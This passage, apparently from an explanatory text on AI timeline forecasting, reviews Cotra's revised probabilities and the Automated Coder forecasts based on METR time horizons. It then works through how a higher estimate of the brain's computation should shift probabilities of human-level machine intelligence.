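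### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier she had given 15% by 2036. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

One of her main reasons was that she had come to think automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate everything else. Programming seemed learnable from short examples, so the expensive long-horizon training might be unnecessary. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. None of her main reasons was a new estimate of the brain.

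One reader of the *Two-year update* found it odd that its probabilities rise by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra answered that spending on training couldn't keep growing as quickly as it was, so the chance per year should eventually fall. The reader agreed but thought uncertainty about when this would happen should make the fall more gradual. Anyone who gives probabilities for several dates can check them the same way by calculating the yearly increases they imply.

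### What timeline forecasters measure in 2026

By 2026, forecasters could observe AI systems doing useful work, so they relied less on comparisons with the brain. Cotra now works at METR and uses its time horizons. In January 2026, her median forecast was that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

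The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning AI good enough that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of new time-horizon data.

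The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines forecasts based on three measures:

- Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up programming. It gets the most weight, partly because it is clearer what value would correspond to an Automated Coder.
- Revenue is easier to observe, but it is a less direct measure of coding ability.
- Time horizon is also easier to measure than uplift, but it is less clear how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

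None of these measures requires an estimate of the brain's computing power. But an Automated Coder is not HLMI. A machine that can replace programmers may be unable to do other jobs, such as sales, so a forecaster still has to judge how long it would take to get from automating software engineering to automating the rest of human work.

The new methods also don't provide a settled value for P(O | C). Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, and that several methods have moved towards earlier dates. They also warn that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check its methods against, and that people with similar training often disagree when looking at the same data. Because the methods share some weaknesses, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts would be.

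### What a higher brain estimate should change

Suppose new research raises the estimate for simulating a brain from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPS because ion channel details turn out to matter. This should lower P(E | C) a great deal, because the simulation would cost a thousand times as much and might never become as cheap as hiring a worker.

The effect on O should be much smaller, because the computation needed to simulate a brain is only an upper limit on what HLMI needs. O should fall only if the research also suggests that matching the brain's performance takes more computation than people thought, and only to the extent that the forecaster uses the brain to estimate what HLMI needs.

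Cotra's formula shows roughly how large this effect is. If the estimate of the computation needed to match the brain rises tenfold, F and N both rise tenfold. The number of training examples rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, so training takes about 63 times as much computation. Later research on language models suggested that the number of examples should grow in direct proportion to N, which would raise the factor from 63 to 100. Epoch's figures imply that effective computing power for training, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, either increase would be made up in less than two years.

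Direct evidence about machines should count for more than estimates of how much computation the brain uses. If a program that runs on 10^15 FLOPS can already do an accountant's job, a higher estimate for the accountant's brain doesn't make the program worse at it. We should instead conclude that machines can do this work with less computation than brains use.

Suppose Anna and Ben both lower P(E | C) from 5% to 1%. Both give brain-based estimates a 20% weight when judging other routes, and the new research lowers those estimates by a fifth. Anna's P(O | C) then falls from 50% to 48%, and Ben's from 2% to 1.92%. If they leave P(O | not C) unchanged, Anna's probability of HLMI falls from 51% to 48%, and Ben's from 6.7% to 2.9%.
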